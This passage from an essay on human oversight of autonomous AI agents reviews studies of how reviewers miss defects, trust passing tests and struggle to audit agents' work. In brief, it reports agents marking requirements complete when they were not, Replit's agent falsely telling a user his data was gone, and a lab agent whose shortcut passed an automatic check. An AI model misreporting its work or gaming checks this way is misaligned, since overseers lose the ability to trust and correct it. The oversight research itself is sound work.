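A specification can also repeat the agent's mistakes. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's record described it as complete, even if it was not. An overseer who trusts the ticks is relying on the agent's own account, which can be false. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Lemkin that his data was gone for good.

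For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The new design would have looked successful if a company had measured only review time and user satisfaction.

*Looks Fine to Me* also found that people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. In its main experiment, 36 people used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. Two of the six programs contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions warned that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed.

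People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Longer reviews probably helped, but the 10.8 minutes include time spent fixing the defect, so the gap overstates the benefit. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Experienced developers can make the same mistake outside a laboratory. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes developers who find agents' code hard to review and treat passing tests as a guarantee that it works. Passing tests can be misleading, as in Checkly's overnight rewrite, where the tests contained the same wrong assumption as the code.

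A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but not for long. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after one with a failed test, participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a correct program came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The samples are small, but the pattern is a concern for scheduled checks, most of which find nothing wrong. If 2% of steps went wrong and the overseer checked every 14 steps, three checks in four would find no error, and the overseer might well become less careful.

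More checks don't necessarily make people better at correcting the problems they see. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents, in which the method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

A person can be useful even if they catch only a small share of errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a human worked with a lead agent and other AI agents. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the other agents' errors. These figures exclude the lead agent's errors, which made up 45% to 61% of the total. Agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the human could also judge whether the results made physical sense. The detection rates count only errors that someone noticed, so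 they don't measure how many went undetected. But they suggest giving the returning overseer the questions that need a person's knowledge and leaving routine checks to software.

### What an audit demands

Some errors don't show in the result, so the overseer has to reconstruct how the agent produced it. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies.

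The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the allowed range and passed the automatic check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined the agent's steps, and the project's lead called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a different set of flies, the shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

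The laboratory also uses quick visual checks. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so a plot in which they move together shows that something is wrong. But this check can miss a subtler error in how items are numbered. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between them without allowing for this, it attaches every label to the wrong video frame, yet the program runs without an error message and the plot still looks right.

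An auditor therefore has to know the proper method and how it usually goes wrong, as well as what a plausible answer looks like. They also need time to read. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Agents working overnight could easily produce a hundred times as much.

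Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps that led to it. This would spare the auditor from reading the whole record, as long as the links are based on what the agent did rather than on its later explanation. They also want organisations to decide in advance who may stop an agent, withdraw its passwords or order it to repeat the work, and to give those people time for the job. Otherwise the overseer may be blamed for a failure they had no practical way to prevent.

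Auditing is unusually easy in the laboratory, because the researchers designed the tasks, knew roughly what the answers should be and could run the agents again. A developer who returns in the morning to new code often has no reference answer, and may have only the agent's tests to judge the code by.

### Minutes since return

None of these studies measured how many errors an overseer catches one, five or thirty minutes after returning, and perhaps no study has yet. *Looks Fine to Me* comes closest, but its participants had just given the agent the task and had not been away. The airspace experiment did interrupt its participants, but it tested whether they noticed changes, not whether they recognised mistakes.

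An experiment could fill this gap. People would give an agent a task and leave for half an hour or overnight, while researchers planted an error in some of the runs. The other runs would contain no error, to show how often people reject good work. On their return, some people would have to approve or reject the work after 2 minutes, others after 10 or 30. Repeating the test with a raw record, a summary and a list of changes would show which shortens context recovery and which only makes people feel ready sooner.

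Without such figures, a developer planning an overnight run has to guess *C*, the time budgeted for context recovery. If an agent can hold a customer table locked for only 15 minutes, nobody yet knows whether a person who has just sat down at the screen will understand the problem in that time.
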